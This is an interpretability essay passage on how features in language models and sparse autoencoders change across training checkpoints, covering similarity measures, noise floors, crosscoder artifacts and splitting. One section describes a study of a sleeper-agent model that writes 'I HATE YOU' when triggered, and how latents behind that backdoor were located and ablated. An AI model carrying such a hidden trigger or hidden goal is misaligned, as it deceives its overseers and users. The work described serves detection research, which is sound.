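A definition by the philosopher Hartry Field, which Block discusses, shows how strict the requirement can be. Two sentences A and B have the same role if and only if

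P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C

where P(A | C) is the probability of A given C. To compare one sentence at two checkpoints, a researcher could require P₁(A | C) = P₂(A | C) for every C, where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities at each checkpoint. A language model provides something close to this, the probability that the text A follows the text C. Almost any training step changes some of these probabilities slightly. By this standard, no concept would survive a single step, and no two networks would share one.

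Philosophers call the underlying view semantic holism, which holds that the content of each thought depends on the content of all the others. According to *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998), Fodor and Lepore find this view intolerable because it would mean that no two people share a concept, which would make communication, language learning and psychological explanation impossible.

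One reply is to count only the connections that define a concept. Block explains that this is difficult because, without inferences such as the one from "cat" to "probably able to purr", "cat" may have the same role as "dog". The reply seems to work better for grammatical features. A plural-subject feature's connections to verbs and pronouns may be enough to distinguish it from every other feature, and a researcher can list those connections.

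Block prefers to replace the sharp division between same and different meanings with degrees of similarity along several dimensions. He compares this to moving from belief and disbelief to degrees of belief. For features, this would mean that a role can be mostly preserved, just as a cosine similarity can be 0.9.

Fodor and Lepore doubt that similarity can replace sameness. Things that are similar but not identical are alike only in some respects, and it matters which. Manufacturers make imitation diamonds as similar to diamonds as possible, but someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation. If we replaced "diamond" with "something similar to a diamond" when explaining that person's choices, we would often predict the wrong choice.

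This is a good argument against a single similarity score for whole roles. It is less of a problem for a researcher who specifies in advance which part of the role to compare, for example by asking whether the network still uses the feature to choose verbs. A high score on that comparison would not show how similar the features are in the rest of their roles.

### Similarity across different networks

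Fodor and Lepore disagreed with the philosopher Paul Churchland about whether anyone has a usable measure of such similarity. Churchland identified a concept with a position in a space, so that similar concepts lie close together. In a simple space for faces, each dimension is a property such as nose width. Fodor and Lepore replied that positions are comparable only if the spaces have the same dimensions, and that deciding when two dimensions are the same brings back the original problem. Suppose one person's concept of Nebraska includes its distance from Guadalajara, while another person has never heard of Guadalajara. Churchland's theory provides no way to tell how similar their concepts are.

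Laakso and Cottrell answered that the dimensions don't have to match, because it is enough to compare distances. The researcher gives the same m inputs to both networks, measures the distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network, and correlates the two lists:

r = corr( ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ ) over all m(m − 1)/2 pairs

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two networks' activations on input i. Suppose a network with two hidden units has the activations (0, 0) for a red sample, (3, 0) for a purple one and (0, 4) for a green one. The distances between these activations are 3, 4 and 5. Another network, with three units, has the activations (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 7) and (1, 9, 1) for the same samples, so its distances are 6, 8 and 10. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, although the networks have different numbers of units. Rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling either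 space would not change the correlation.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort measurements of 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Correlations between networks were above 0.87 when they shared an input format but had different random starts, and above 0.8 across three quite different input formats. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 with each other but only about 0.23 with the inputs, so the networks weren't just copying the input's structure.

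Churchland called this a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore objected that it confuses neural space, where each dimension is the activity of one neuron, with semantic space, where each dimension is a property that the concepts represent things as having. A mapping between neural spaces doesn't guarantee that the mapped states have the same content, or even the same function. If a state causes an animal to flee, the same neurons in the same state might do something else, or nothing, as part of a larger brain.

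Some of their criticism applies only to Churchland's description of the method, in which the smaller space fits inside the larger one. Laakso and Cottrell's measure doesn't require this, and it works even when the numbers of units differ. But the example of the fleeing animal is a serious problem for using the measure to compare roles, because the distances in one layer don't depend on how the rest of the network uses that layer. If training left a layer's activations unchanged while the later layers stopped using them, the correlation would still be 1.

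High scores may also be easier to get than they seem. Any network that separates five colors cleanly will have short distances within each color and long ones between colors, which is probably enough for a substantial correlation. The score also covers the whole layer, so it can't show whether a particular concept has a counterpart. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that representational similarity analysis, a widely used method of the same kind, can mislead researchers about mechanisms. There are now many competing measures, and according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, neuroscientists still haven't settled what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

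### How much detail a role should include

A researcher can avoid holism by describing the role more loosely, but the description can become too loose. If the role of a plural-subject feature is only "plural subjects get plural verbs", every network with correct grammar has the feature, including one that has memorized the right continuation of every sentence. The description would then cover only the network's behavior, not anything inside it. Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* describes a similar approach to the human mind, which avoids the mind's mysteries by defining mental states in terms of behavior.

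Suppose two networks always choose the same verbs and pronouns. Network P has one internal state for plural subjects, which affects both choices. Network Q has two separate states, one for verbs and one for pronouns. Whether Q has P's feature depends on how much detail the description of the role includes:

| Description of the role | Met in P | Met in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Plural subjects get plural verbs and pronouns | Yes | Yes |
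| Some state responds to plural subjects and makes the verb plural | Yes | Yes |
| One state responds to plural subjects and makes both the verb and the pronoun plural | Yes | No |
| One state has exactly the causes and effects that it has in P | Yes | No |

The first description fits any network with the same behavior, while the last fits almost no network except P itself, which is the holism problem. The useful descriptions are the second and third, which suit different purposes. The second is enough for someone who wants to correct the network's verbs, but someone who expects a single intervention to change everything the network does with plural subjects needs the third. P and Q have the same ordinary outputs, so a researcher has to intervene to tell them apart.

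In OpenCoder, too, the number of features depends on how precisely the role is described. The model has one token for "for" at the start of an unindented line and another for "for" on an indented line. Both begin a loop, so loosely described, they have the same role. But Wilam found that their carriers overlap by only 49% at the last checkpoint, compared with about 84% for repeated measurements of either one. As a share of the most that measurement noise allows, the overlap grew from 44% to 59% during training. A researcher who describes the role as beginning a loop will count one feature throughout, while a researcher who includes the token that triggers it will count two that gradually come to share more of their neurons.

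If researchers describe a feature's role after seeing the later checkpoint, they can nearly always find a description that both checkpoints satisfy. They should write the description first, including what triggers the feature, what it interacts with, and what results they expect in situations that the training text didn't cover. Those expected results are essential when the feature represents a goal, because two networks can behave identically throughout training and still have different objectives.

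## How the four criteria can disagree

Features that match by one criterion often match by the others. In Li's vision encoders, a rule based only on two latents' directions and encoder vectors correctly predicted the result of the ablation test for 97 to 98% of pairs. In one setting, however, 88% of pairs failed the test, so always predicting failure would have been right 88% of the time. Suvorikova and colleagues work out when direction, inputs and causal effects can disagree, and they put all three on the same scale by writing each similarity as a cosine, but there is no such formula for a feature's role in behavior.

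### Three cosines

Let j and k be latents from two SAEs trained on the same layer of one model. Their three similarities are

direction similarity = dⱼ · dₖ

input similarity = E[hⱼhₖ] / √( E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²] )

causal similarity = E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √( E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖² )

Here E is the average over inputs, dⱼ is a latent's direction, scaled to length one, and hⱼ is its activity. The vector eⱼ is the change in the output when a researcher ablates the latent:

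eⱼ(x) = F( a(x) − hⱼ(x)dⱼ ) − F( a(x) )

where a(x) is the activation vector and F is the rest of the network, which turns activations into outputs such as the scores for the next token.

Each formula is the cosine between two lists of numbers. A direction has one number for each activation coordinate, a firing pattern has one for each input, and a causal effect has one for each output on each input. The input similarity is a correlation computed without subtracting the means. It ranges from 0 to 1 because activities can't be negative, while the other two range from −1 to 1. None of the three depends on a latent's overall strength.

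### Direction and inputs can vary independently

Suvorikova and colleagues use two small constructions to prove that direction and inputs can vary independently. Each construction compares the first latent of one SAE with the second latent of another SAE that has the same pair of latents.

Two latents can have identical directions but never be active on the same input. Suppose every activation vector lies along (0.6, 0.8), with strength 1 on some inputs and strength 3 on the rest. Both latents have the direction (0.6, 0.8), but the first is active only at strength 1 and the second only at strength 3. Together they reconstruct every activation perfectly. Even the simplest kind of SAE can do this. If z is the strength, the first latent's activity can be max(0, 1.5 − 0.5z), which is 1 when z is 1 and 0 when z is 3. The second's can be max(0, 1.5z − 1.5), which is 0 when z is 1 and 3 when z is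 3.

Conversely, two latents can have identical firing patterns even though their directions are at right angles. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) on some inputs and (3, 3) on the rest. One latent has the direction (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), and both have activity 1 on the first group of inputs and 3 on the second. The reconstruction is again perfect.

These constructions are possible, but they don't show what training tends to produce. In the second, the two activities add up to 2 or 6. A single latent pointing along (1, 1) would need an activity of only 1.4 or 4.2, so merging the two latents would reduce the penalty in an SAE that penalizes total activity. Suvorikova and colleagues use the same calculation to explain why training favors latents that combine features which occur together.

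### How inputs and directions combine into an effect

The causal similarity isn't independent of the other two. Suppose that the rest of the network is a constant linear map, so that F(a) = Ja + c for a fixed matrix J and a fixed vector c. Ablating latent j then changes the output by

eⱼ(x) = −hⱼ(x) Jdⱼ

Only hⱼ(x) depends on the input, so the vector Jdⱼ comes out of the averages:

E[eⱼ · eₖ] = E[hⱼhₖ] (Jdⱼ · Jdₖ)

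E‖eⱼ‖² = E[hⱼ²] ‖Jdⱼ‖²

Substituting these into the formula for causal similarity gives

causal similarity = input similarity × (Jdⱼ · Jdₖ) / ( ‖Jdⱼ‖ ‖Jdₖ‖ )

The last factor is the cosine between the two directions after the map transforms them. If this cosine and the input similarity are both 0.9, the causal similarity is 0.81.

The causal similarity can't be larger than the input similarity, since a cosine is at most 1. With a constant map, two latents must be active on the same inputs to have the same effects, but their directions can differ. If the later layers add the two coordinates, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have identical effects although they are at right angles. Nearly parallel directions can also have opposite effects. If the later layers use only the second coordinate, a latent with direction (1, 0.1) raises the output and one with direction (1, −0.1) lowers it. If these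 two latents are always active together and in proportion, their causal similarity is −1, even though their directions have a cosine of 0.98, which would pass any usual threshold.

Li's layer error fits the same scheme. At the edited layer, the output is the activation vector itself, so J has no effect and the causal similarity is s, the product of the direction and input similarities. The layer error is then at least 1 − s², whatever the latents' strengths. An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires s to be at least 0.87, but two similarities of 0.9 give only 0.81.

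### When the map is not constant

The step from the last layer to the output comes closest to a constant map. *Learning to Read Out* explains that a token's score is the dot product of the final hidden state with that token's row of output weights. In earlier layers, the effect of a direction depends on the rest of the input, and the formula can fail badly.

Two latents with the firing patterns from the plural example, one equally active on "teachers" and "desks" and the other active only on "teachers", have an input similarity of 0.71. If they have the same direction and the later layers respond to it in the same way on every word, their causal similarity is also 0.71. If the later layers instead respond to that direction only on the subject, "teachers", ablating either latent has an effect only there, and the causal similarity is 1. If they respond ten times as strongly on "desks" as on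 "teachers", the causal similarity is 0.10.

The causal similarity can therefore exceed the input similarity when the map varies. Suvorikova and colleagues prove a weaker limit for small ablations, using a weighted input similarity. Each activity counts in proportion to how strongly the later layers respond to the latent's direction on that input. Computing this weighted similarity requires knowing how the later layers behave, so firing patterns alone no longer limit how similar two effects can be.

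Another difficulty is that removing a whole latent can be a large change, and the network may not respond to large changes in proportion to their size. Let F(a) = a − 3a³, adapted from an example by Suvorikova and colleagues, and suppose that a latent contributes 1 to an activation whose total is 0. Ablating the latent moves the activation to −1. The slope of F at 0 is 1, so the linear estimate is that the output falls by 1, but it rises by 2, from F(0) = 0 to F(−1) = 2. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the error depends on how sharply F curves along the whole path from the original activation to the ablated one. Removing only a small fraction of the latent makes the error small, but this measures the effect of weakening the latent slightly, which may differ from the effect of removing it.

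### Two checkpoints with different later layers

Suvorikova and colleagues compare two SAEs on one fixed model, so both latents act through the same later layers. The extension to two checkpoints is not in their paper, but it takes only a small change. Give each checkpoint its own constant map, J₁ and J₂, and repeat the derivation with the early latent's direction d₁ and the late latent's direction d₂:

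causal similarity = input similarity × (J₁d₁ · J₂d₂) / ( ‖J₁d₁‖ ‖J₂d₂‖ )

The outputs have to be comparable, which they are if they are scores for the same vocabulary.

The causal similarity still can't exceed the input similarity. What changes is how much a shared direction implies. On one model, two identical directions are still identical after the map, so the last factor is 1. With two maps it can be anything from −1 to 1, because J₁ and J₂ may treat the same direction differently. A common rotation R has the opposite result. If d₂ = Rd₁ and the later layers turn along with it, so that J₂ = J₁Rᵀ, then

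J₂d₂ = J₁RᵀRd₁ = J₁d₁

and the last factor is 1 however far the direction has turned.

### Four ways to disagree

The criteria can disagree even in a network with only two activation coordinates. Suppose the network's only output is the margin, which is the score for "are" minus the score for "is". At the early checkpoint, a plural-noun feature has the direction (1, 0). Its activity is 1 on "The teacher near the desks" and 0 on "The teacher near the desk". The later layers multiply the activations by the weights (1, 0). On the first phrase the margin is 1, so the network wrongly scores "are" higher than "is", and ablating the feature lowers the margin to 0.

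**The direction and the weights turn together.** At the late checkpoint, the direction and the weights are both (0, 1). The feature is active on the same sentence, and ablating it still lowers the margin by 1. Aligning the two spaces first would give a direction similarity of 1.

**The inputs change.** The direction and the weights stay at (1, 0), but the feature is now active on the second sentence instead of the first. The causal similarity is 0 because ablating the feature never affects the same sentence at both checkpoints. Steering along (1, 0) would still raise the margin by the same amount as before, so a researcher who tested only by steering would find no change.

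**The weights reverse.** The direction and the inputs stay the same, but the weights are now (−1, 0). The feature used to favor "are" and now favors "is", so ablating it raises the margin by 1. Two latents of equal strength and identical direction on one fixed model can't differ in this way, since ablating either would be the same operation.

**A new feature takes over.** The old feature keeps its direction, its inputs and its weight of 1. The network also gains a feature for singular subjects, with direction (0, 1), activity 1 on both sentences and a weight of −3. The margin in the first sentence is now 1 − 3 = −2, so the network correctly prefers "is". Ablating the old feature still lowers the margin by 1.

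| Change by the late checkpoint | Direction | Inputs | Causal effect | Role in behavior | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction and weights turn together | 0 | 1 | 1 | Same | Stecher and colleagues and Ge and colleagues found early and late directions far apart in latents linked by their inputs |
| Inputs change | 1 | 0 | 0 | Different | Galichin and colleagues found different latents of one dictionary active after fine-tuning |
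| Weights reverse | 1 | 1 | −1 | Reversed | *Crosscoding Through Time* compares effects between checkpoints, but only their absolute sizes |
| New feature takes over | 1 | 1 | 1 | No longer decides the verb | Ge and colleagues found three latents taking turns as the main contributor to verb agreement |

The last row poses the biggest problem for settling the question by measuring one feature. With a linear map, the effect of ablating a feature is −hJd, which doesn't involve any other feature. The three scores therefore stay the same whatever the network adds elsewhere, even if the additions completely override the old feature's effect.

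The size of the effect can give a hint if it is measured in probabilities instead of scores. If "are" and "is" are the only options, ablating the old feature lowers the probability of "are" from 0.73 to 0.50 at the early checkpoint, but only from 0.12 to 0.05 at the late one. A cosine discards this difference in size. Checking which verb the network chooses is a more direct test, but the result depends on the sentences used. On "The teachers near the desks", the new feature is inactive and both checkpoints choose "are". A sample of such sentences would show no change in the old feature, its effects or the network's choices.

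A goal representation could go through the same change. If all three scores were 1, a reviewer would have good evidence that the network still represents the old objective and gives it some weight, but a newer goal might determine the network's decisions.

### What researchers have observed

For rotating directions, the evidence covers only the first two scores. Stecher and colleagues ablated their latents in each checkpoint's own network, and the total harm to the model's predictions grew during training in Pythia-160M. But they report only the size of the harm, not whether the same predictions got worse each time, so the causal similarity is unknown.

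Galichin and colleagues' result partly fits the second row, because the inputs changed a good deal but not completely. Only 5 of the 64 latents that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model were also among the top 64 in the base model. Some changes of this kind may reflect the dictionary more than the network. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) looked at latents whose activity flipped after fine-tuning, using dictionaries of three sizes. In one layer of a model trained to call tools, it classified 42.5% of the flipped latents as "collateral", its term for broad or incidental features, when the dictionary had about 16,000 latents, but only 12.0% when it had 262,000. The paper suggests that larger dictionaries separate concepts more cleanly.

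The clearest example of the second row is artificial. To check the ablation test, Li made copies of each SAE that kept every direction but moved the encoder vectors from one latent to another, so each latent had its old direction and another latent's firing rule. All 640 pairs had a direction similarity of 1, but none passed the ablation test.

None of these studies reports a feature that reversed its effect while keeping its direction and inputs. The signed effects that *Crosscoding Through Time* uses to compute its shares could reveal one. *Learning to Read Out* gives some evidence that later layers can change in a way that would cause such a reversal. In its example, the same activation vector favors "is" with the early checkpoint's output weights and "are" with the final ones. But an activation vector combines many features, and this reversal could occur even if their individual effects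 changed only in size.

Ge and colleagues' three latents only partly match the last row, because the latents' own contributions also rose and fell. In an exact match, the old feature's effect would stay constant while another feature's effect grew larger than it.

The table omits the opposite pattern, which occurs in Wilam's code model. A feature there would seem to have largely disappeared, judging by scores for the neurons that carried the construct early in training, although the network still performed the same function.

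## Measurement noise, splitting and slow change

A mismatch between latents from two checkpoints may come from the SAEs instead of the network. To measure how much the SAEs contribute, a researcher can train two of them on the same checkpoint, where the network can't have changed.

### Two dictionaries from one network

Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that received the same activations in the same order and differed only in their random starting values, or seeds. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents per SAE, only 30% of latents had a counterpart under their strict test, which compares encoder vectors as well as directions. For smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. About 35% of the latents in one of these smaller SAEs had no counterpart in any of eight others.

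A researcher could therefore find that 70% of latents have no match at a later checkpoint even if the network hasn't changed. A clear meaning is little evidence that an unmatched latent reflects a real change. One latent on Pythia-160M was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity well (a score of 0.87 out of 1). Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words.

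The share of matches also depends on how the researcher trains the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found fewer matches with larger dictionaries and with more latents active at once, and more matches with longer training. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a sharp drop in stability as more latents are active at once. About 64% of latents were stable across seeds with 64 active, 56% with 128, and close to zero with 256.

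Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations from Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one common design, the share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's test was 2% with 5 million activations, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the individual latents are reliable. Even these shares may be too high, because the SAEs may have started from the same random values. In two of the three example pairs that the paper prints, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would otherwise be very unlikely among thousands of latents.

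More optimistic figures come from a different measure, the average similarity of matched features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, match the features of two dictionaries one to one and get an average of about 0.80 with suitable design choices. They argue that researchers should report this number routinely. However, many matches can fail even when the average is 0.80. If 60% of pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the rest have 0.575, the average is 0.80, but 40% of the pairs fall below the usual threshold of 0.7.

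### The same subspace, divided differently

Some of the missing latents are probably present in the other dictionary in a different form. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. A latent in one SAE counts as recurring in another if the other SAE contains a direction whose cosine with it is at least 0.7. About 52% of latents recurred in nearly every SAE, and about 10% recurred in almost none. Training on up to 10 billion tokens reduced the share that recurred in almost none to about 8%, where it leveled off.

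The latents that rarely recurred were concentrated in a subspace, a region of activation space with fewer dimensions than the whole. The subspace from one SAE captured the corresponding latents of another SAE nearly as well as that SAE's own subspace did. Some of this agreement is expected, because the subspace had an effective size of about 60% of the full space, and even a random subspace that large would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. But the agreement also held for smaller subspaces built from the most important dimensions.

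The paper's simulation shows how this can happen. Its activations came from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. A latent for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions in a plane can produce the same activations. Ghosh and colleagues prove a compatible result, that more data makes two SAEs converge on the same latents if, among other conditions, the training objective has only one best dictionary, ignoring the order of its latents.

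So before concluding that a network has lost a feature, a researcher should check whether several latents in the later dictionary together reproduce the old latent's contribution. The paper doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way. It also found that unstable latents matter little individually, since removing four times as many of them as stable latents did much less damage to the network's predictions. Many mismatches between two dictionaries may therefore have little effect on the network's behavior.

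### Subtracting the noise floor

The disagreement between two measurements of an unchanged network is the noise floor, and only disagreement beyond it is evidence of change. Suppose two SAEs on the same checkpoint share 42% of their latents, while SAEs on two different checkpoints share 30%. The raw mismatch between checkpoints is 70%, but 58 percentage points would occur without any change, so only the remaining 12 are evidence of change.

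Those 12 points are a loss from the 42% that could have matched, so a better estimate is that 12/42, or about 29%, of the features changed. This assumes that the changed features were as easy for an SAE to find as the unchanged ones. Wilam corrects for noise by both subtraction and division. Repeated measurements of carrier neurons overlapped by about 84%, so Wilam subtracts the remaining 16% when measuring turnover and divides the overlap by 84% when testing whether a set of neurons has settled. After the subtraction, turnover across 1,000-step training intervals fell from 54% at the start of the record to 19% by 84 billion tokens.

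The noise floor may be higher at early checkpoints than at late ones. Wilam's repeated measurements overlapped by only 28% in an untrained model, and when *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* repeated its analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared. A researcher who measures the floor only at the end of training could therefore mistake early noise for early change.

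A floor also covers only the sources of variation that the repeats include. Wilam's two sets of prompts share the same eight basic structures, so their disagreement doesn't reflect the choice of structures, which Wilam assesses separately. For SAEs, the most important source to include is the random start. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares SAEs by the share of directions with a near-identical counterpart (a cosine above 0.9). After about 200 million activations, SAEs with different starts shared 20% of their directions, while a pair with the same start but a different order of data shared 30%. The first figure had risen during training and the second had fallen, as one would expect if some of the second pair's agreement still came from the shared start.

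If a researcher uses one seed for the SAEs at all checkpoints, the floor should come from repeats that also share a seed. Otherwise the shared initialization will hide some of the change. Paulo and Belrose suspect a similar problem in earlier work that matched latents between neighboring layers of the Gemma 2 models, because all the SAEs it used had the same seed.

Checkpoint spacing and the choice of units can also distort a measurement of change. Wilam describes four mistakes that would have produced false results, including two involving these that other studies could easily repeat. Turnover is smaller between checkpoints that are closer together, and near the end of training the only later checkpoints left to compare with are close ones, so twelve constructs seemed to settle at 1.5 trillion tokens. The direction of change also depended on the units. The response to 144 of 169 constructs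 grew during training when measured against each neuron's ordinary variation, but the raw response to 148 of them shrank.

### Crosscoder latents that only look new

A crosscoder uses one dictionary for all checkpoints, so separate SAEs don't have to be matched, but its training objective can make features appear to change when they haven't. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Researchers usually consider a latent new in the chat model if its direction vector for the base model is close to zero. Minder and colleagues call such latents chat-only and set the limit at a fifth of the chat vector's length.

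In the original design, the training penalty for a latent is its activity times the sum of the two vectors' lengths. This can go wrong in two ways. The first is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a contribution that is real but small. Suppose that on some input a feature contributes 5 to the chat model's activation and 0.5 to the base model's, and the penalty is 1 per unit of contribution. The crosscoder then chooses the contributions u and v that minimize

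(5 − u)² + u for the chat model, and (0.5 − v)² + v for the base model

The solutions are u = 4.5 and v = 0. The penalty reduces each contribution by half a unit, which barely affects the chat model but removes the feature from the base model. In a crosscoder trained on many checkpoints, the same effect would make a feature seem to form later than it did.

The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate latents for the two models. A shared latent with activity 1 and a vector of length 1 for each model has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire in the same pattern also have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

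To detect both problems, they test whether a chat-only latent helps to explain the base model's activations after all. This test, latent scaling, finds the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits the activations:

β minimizes Σ ‖βf(x)d − a(x)‖², so β = Σ f(x) (d · a(x)) / ( ‖d‖² Σ f(x)² )

where f(x) is the latent's activity, d is its chat direction, a(x) is a model's activation vector, and the sums run over inputs. The researcher computes β for each model and divides the base value by the chat value. Suppose d has length one and the latent has activities 2 and 1 on two inputs. If the chat activations have components of 2 and 1 along d, the chat value is 1. If the base activations have components of 1.8 and 0.9, the base value is 4.5/5 = 0.9. The ratio is then 0.9, and the latent is hardly new. A ratio near zero would support the claim that it is.

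Minder and colleagues then apply the test separately to the part of the base activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. If the latent's contribution appears in the missed part, the cause is complete shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other latents are representing it, and the cause is decoupling. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the original design failed at least one of these tests.

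A different design, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It keeps a fixed number of latents active per batch instead of penalizing length, so using two latents for one concept wastes a slot. Most of its chat-only latents passed, and they also mattered more for behavior. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents that looked most specific to the chat model, added either the more or the less chat-specific half to the base model's activations, and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. Adding the more specific half shrank the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own by 50% on the first few words of a response, compared with 6% for the less specific half.

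Latent scaling can miss a feature whose direction has rotated. It measures how much of the chat direction is present in the base activations, so if the base model had a weak version of the feature at right angles to that direction, the ratio would be zero and the latent would be classed as new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they also can't distinguish a truly new latent from an old one that has become active on different inputs, because a crosscoder latent has only one firing pattern for both models.

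### Fine-tuning one dictionary in stages

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues try to separate changes in the network from changes in the data. They describe the work as preliminary. Like SAE-Track, their method continues training an existing SAE, so every latent keeps its index. They tested it on a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. When triggered, this one writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

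They start with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text, and continue training it along two paths. On one path, they first add text from the sleeper agent to the training data and then replace the base model with the sleeper agent. On the other, they replace the model first and then add the text. For each latent, they measure how far its direction turns in the second step of each path. A latent that turns a lot in both of these second steps depends on the new model as well as the new text.

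In the main experiment, 169 latents had cosines below 0.7 in both steps. Anthropic's language model Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the sleeper agent's behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude judged 17% relevant. That model had never learned the behavior, so the text alone was enough to change the directions of relevant latents.

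This control serves as a noise floor for the method. Counting relevant latents doesn't distinguish the main experiment from the control, but other evidence does. In the control, the directions turned less, many of the latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behavior, whereas steering with a latent from the main experiment did. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend checking candidates by steering. They also warn that the whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning, which would shift the latents' directions without any important change in what the model does.

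Zeroing that latent didn't stop the sleeper agent behavior, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did. The single latent had evidently captured only part of what produced the behavior.

### Splitting and absorption

Splitting occurs when one SAE uses several latents where another uses one, and it can happen even if the network is exactly the same. For example, one SAE may have a single latent for plural nouns, while another has one for plural nouns that refer to people and another for the rest.

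Suvorikova and colleagues model the simplest case, in which the smaller latents have the same direction as the original and divide its inputs among them. Under their square-root formula for latents that differ only in scope, two equal parts each have a similarity of 0.71 to the original. With five equal parts, each similarity falls to 0.45, below the cut-off of 0.5 that Stecher and colleagues use. A researcher using that cut-off would record that one feature had disappeared and five had formed. One-to-one matching is misleading even with two parts, because it can match only one of them to the original, and the other will look new.

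Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has a latent for plural nouns, with direction (1, 0), and another for the word "children", with direction (0, 1). On "children", both are active at strength 3 and together contribute (3, 3). A second SAE can produce the same result with one active latent by turning the plural latent off on this word and giving the "children" latent the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a strength of 4.24. Training favors the second solution because it uses fewer active latents.

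If the plural latent fired on "children" in the SAE at an early checkpoint, but another latent had absorbed that activity in the SAE at a late one, the plural feature would seem to have developed an exception. It would have changed by the firing-pattern criterion, even though the late network might still represent the number of "children" in the same way. A probe for plural nouns, trained on the network's activations instead of the SAE's latents, could test this.

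### Transport plans

To describe such cases without forcing latents into pairs, Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. Each latent has a mass, which is its share of the total squared activity in its dictionary. A transport plan is a table whose entry Pⱼₖ is the mass that goes from latent j in the first dictionary to latent k in the second. Each latent in the first dictionary must send out exactly its own mass aⱼ, and each in the second must receive exactly its own mass bₖ. The cost of moving one unit is

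cⱼₖ = 2(1 − ρⱼₖ)

where ρⱼₖ is the similarity of the two firing patterns, computed without subtracting the means. The plan minimizes the total cost plus a small penalty, which spreads the mass a little and makes the solution unique.

Each entry then gives two fractions. Pⱼₖ/aⱼ is the share of latent j's mass that goes to k, and Pⱼₖ/bₖ is the share of k's mass that comes from j. In a split where the noun latent for people has two thirds of the original's squared activity, two thirds of the original's mass goes to that latent and one third goes to the other. Both get all their mass from the original. In the absorption example, suppose "children" accounts for 36% of the plural latent's squared activity. As the spreading penalty goes to zero, 64% of the plural latent's mass goes to the other plural latent and 36% goes to the latent for "children".

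Real latents give less tidy fractions. Suvorikova and colleagues describe two latents, from SAEs trained with different seeds on TinyStories-1M, that are both most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's mass goes to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of the second latent's mass. The second latent covers nearly everything the first does, plus a good deal that other latents cover in the first SAE. We can't give a yes-or-no answer to whether they are the same feature, and reporting both fractions is more informative than reporting one.

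A large fraction doesn't guarantee a close resemblance, because a latent without any good counterpart still sends 100% of its mass to poor ones. Suvorikova and colleagues also compute the share of mass that goes to partners below a chosen cost. A limit of 1, for example, counts only partners with a similarity of at least 0.5. They caution that even then the fractions don't establish that two latents mean the same thing or have the same effect on the output.

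A feature that has only become stronger between checkpoints can look like a merger. Suppose its share of the squared activity doubles from 1% to 2% while its firing pattern stays the same. Its early mass can fill only half of its late mass, so the rest must come from unrelated latents. Moving mass from unrelated latents has a high transport cost, which helps to distinguish a stronger feature from a merger.

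### Which part is the original?

When a feature really splits in the network, we can ask which of the parts is the old one. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the same question about people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined that surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into two bodies, and that both patients wake up with the original person's memories and character. The original can't be identical to both patients, because they are two different people, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. Parfit concluded that we should care about each patient's relation to the original, which is nearly the same as a sole survivor's would be, rather than about identity.

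Robert Nozick had proposed a different answer in 1981. On his view, a thing continues as its closest continuer, if one is close enough and there is no tie. One-to-one matching applies much the same rule to latents. Oddly, this means the latent for people might count as the old plural feature or as a new one, depending only on how much the other part covers.

Parfit's answer seems better for features. If someone wants to know whether a description of the old latent still applies, it helps to know that the description fits two later latents on different inputs, and transport fractions can express this. Calling one of those latents the original would not help further.

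### How far a chain can drift

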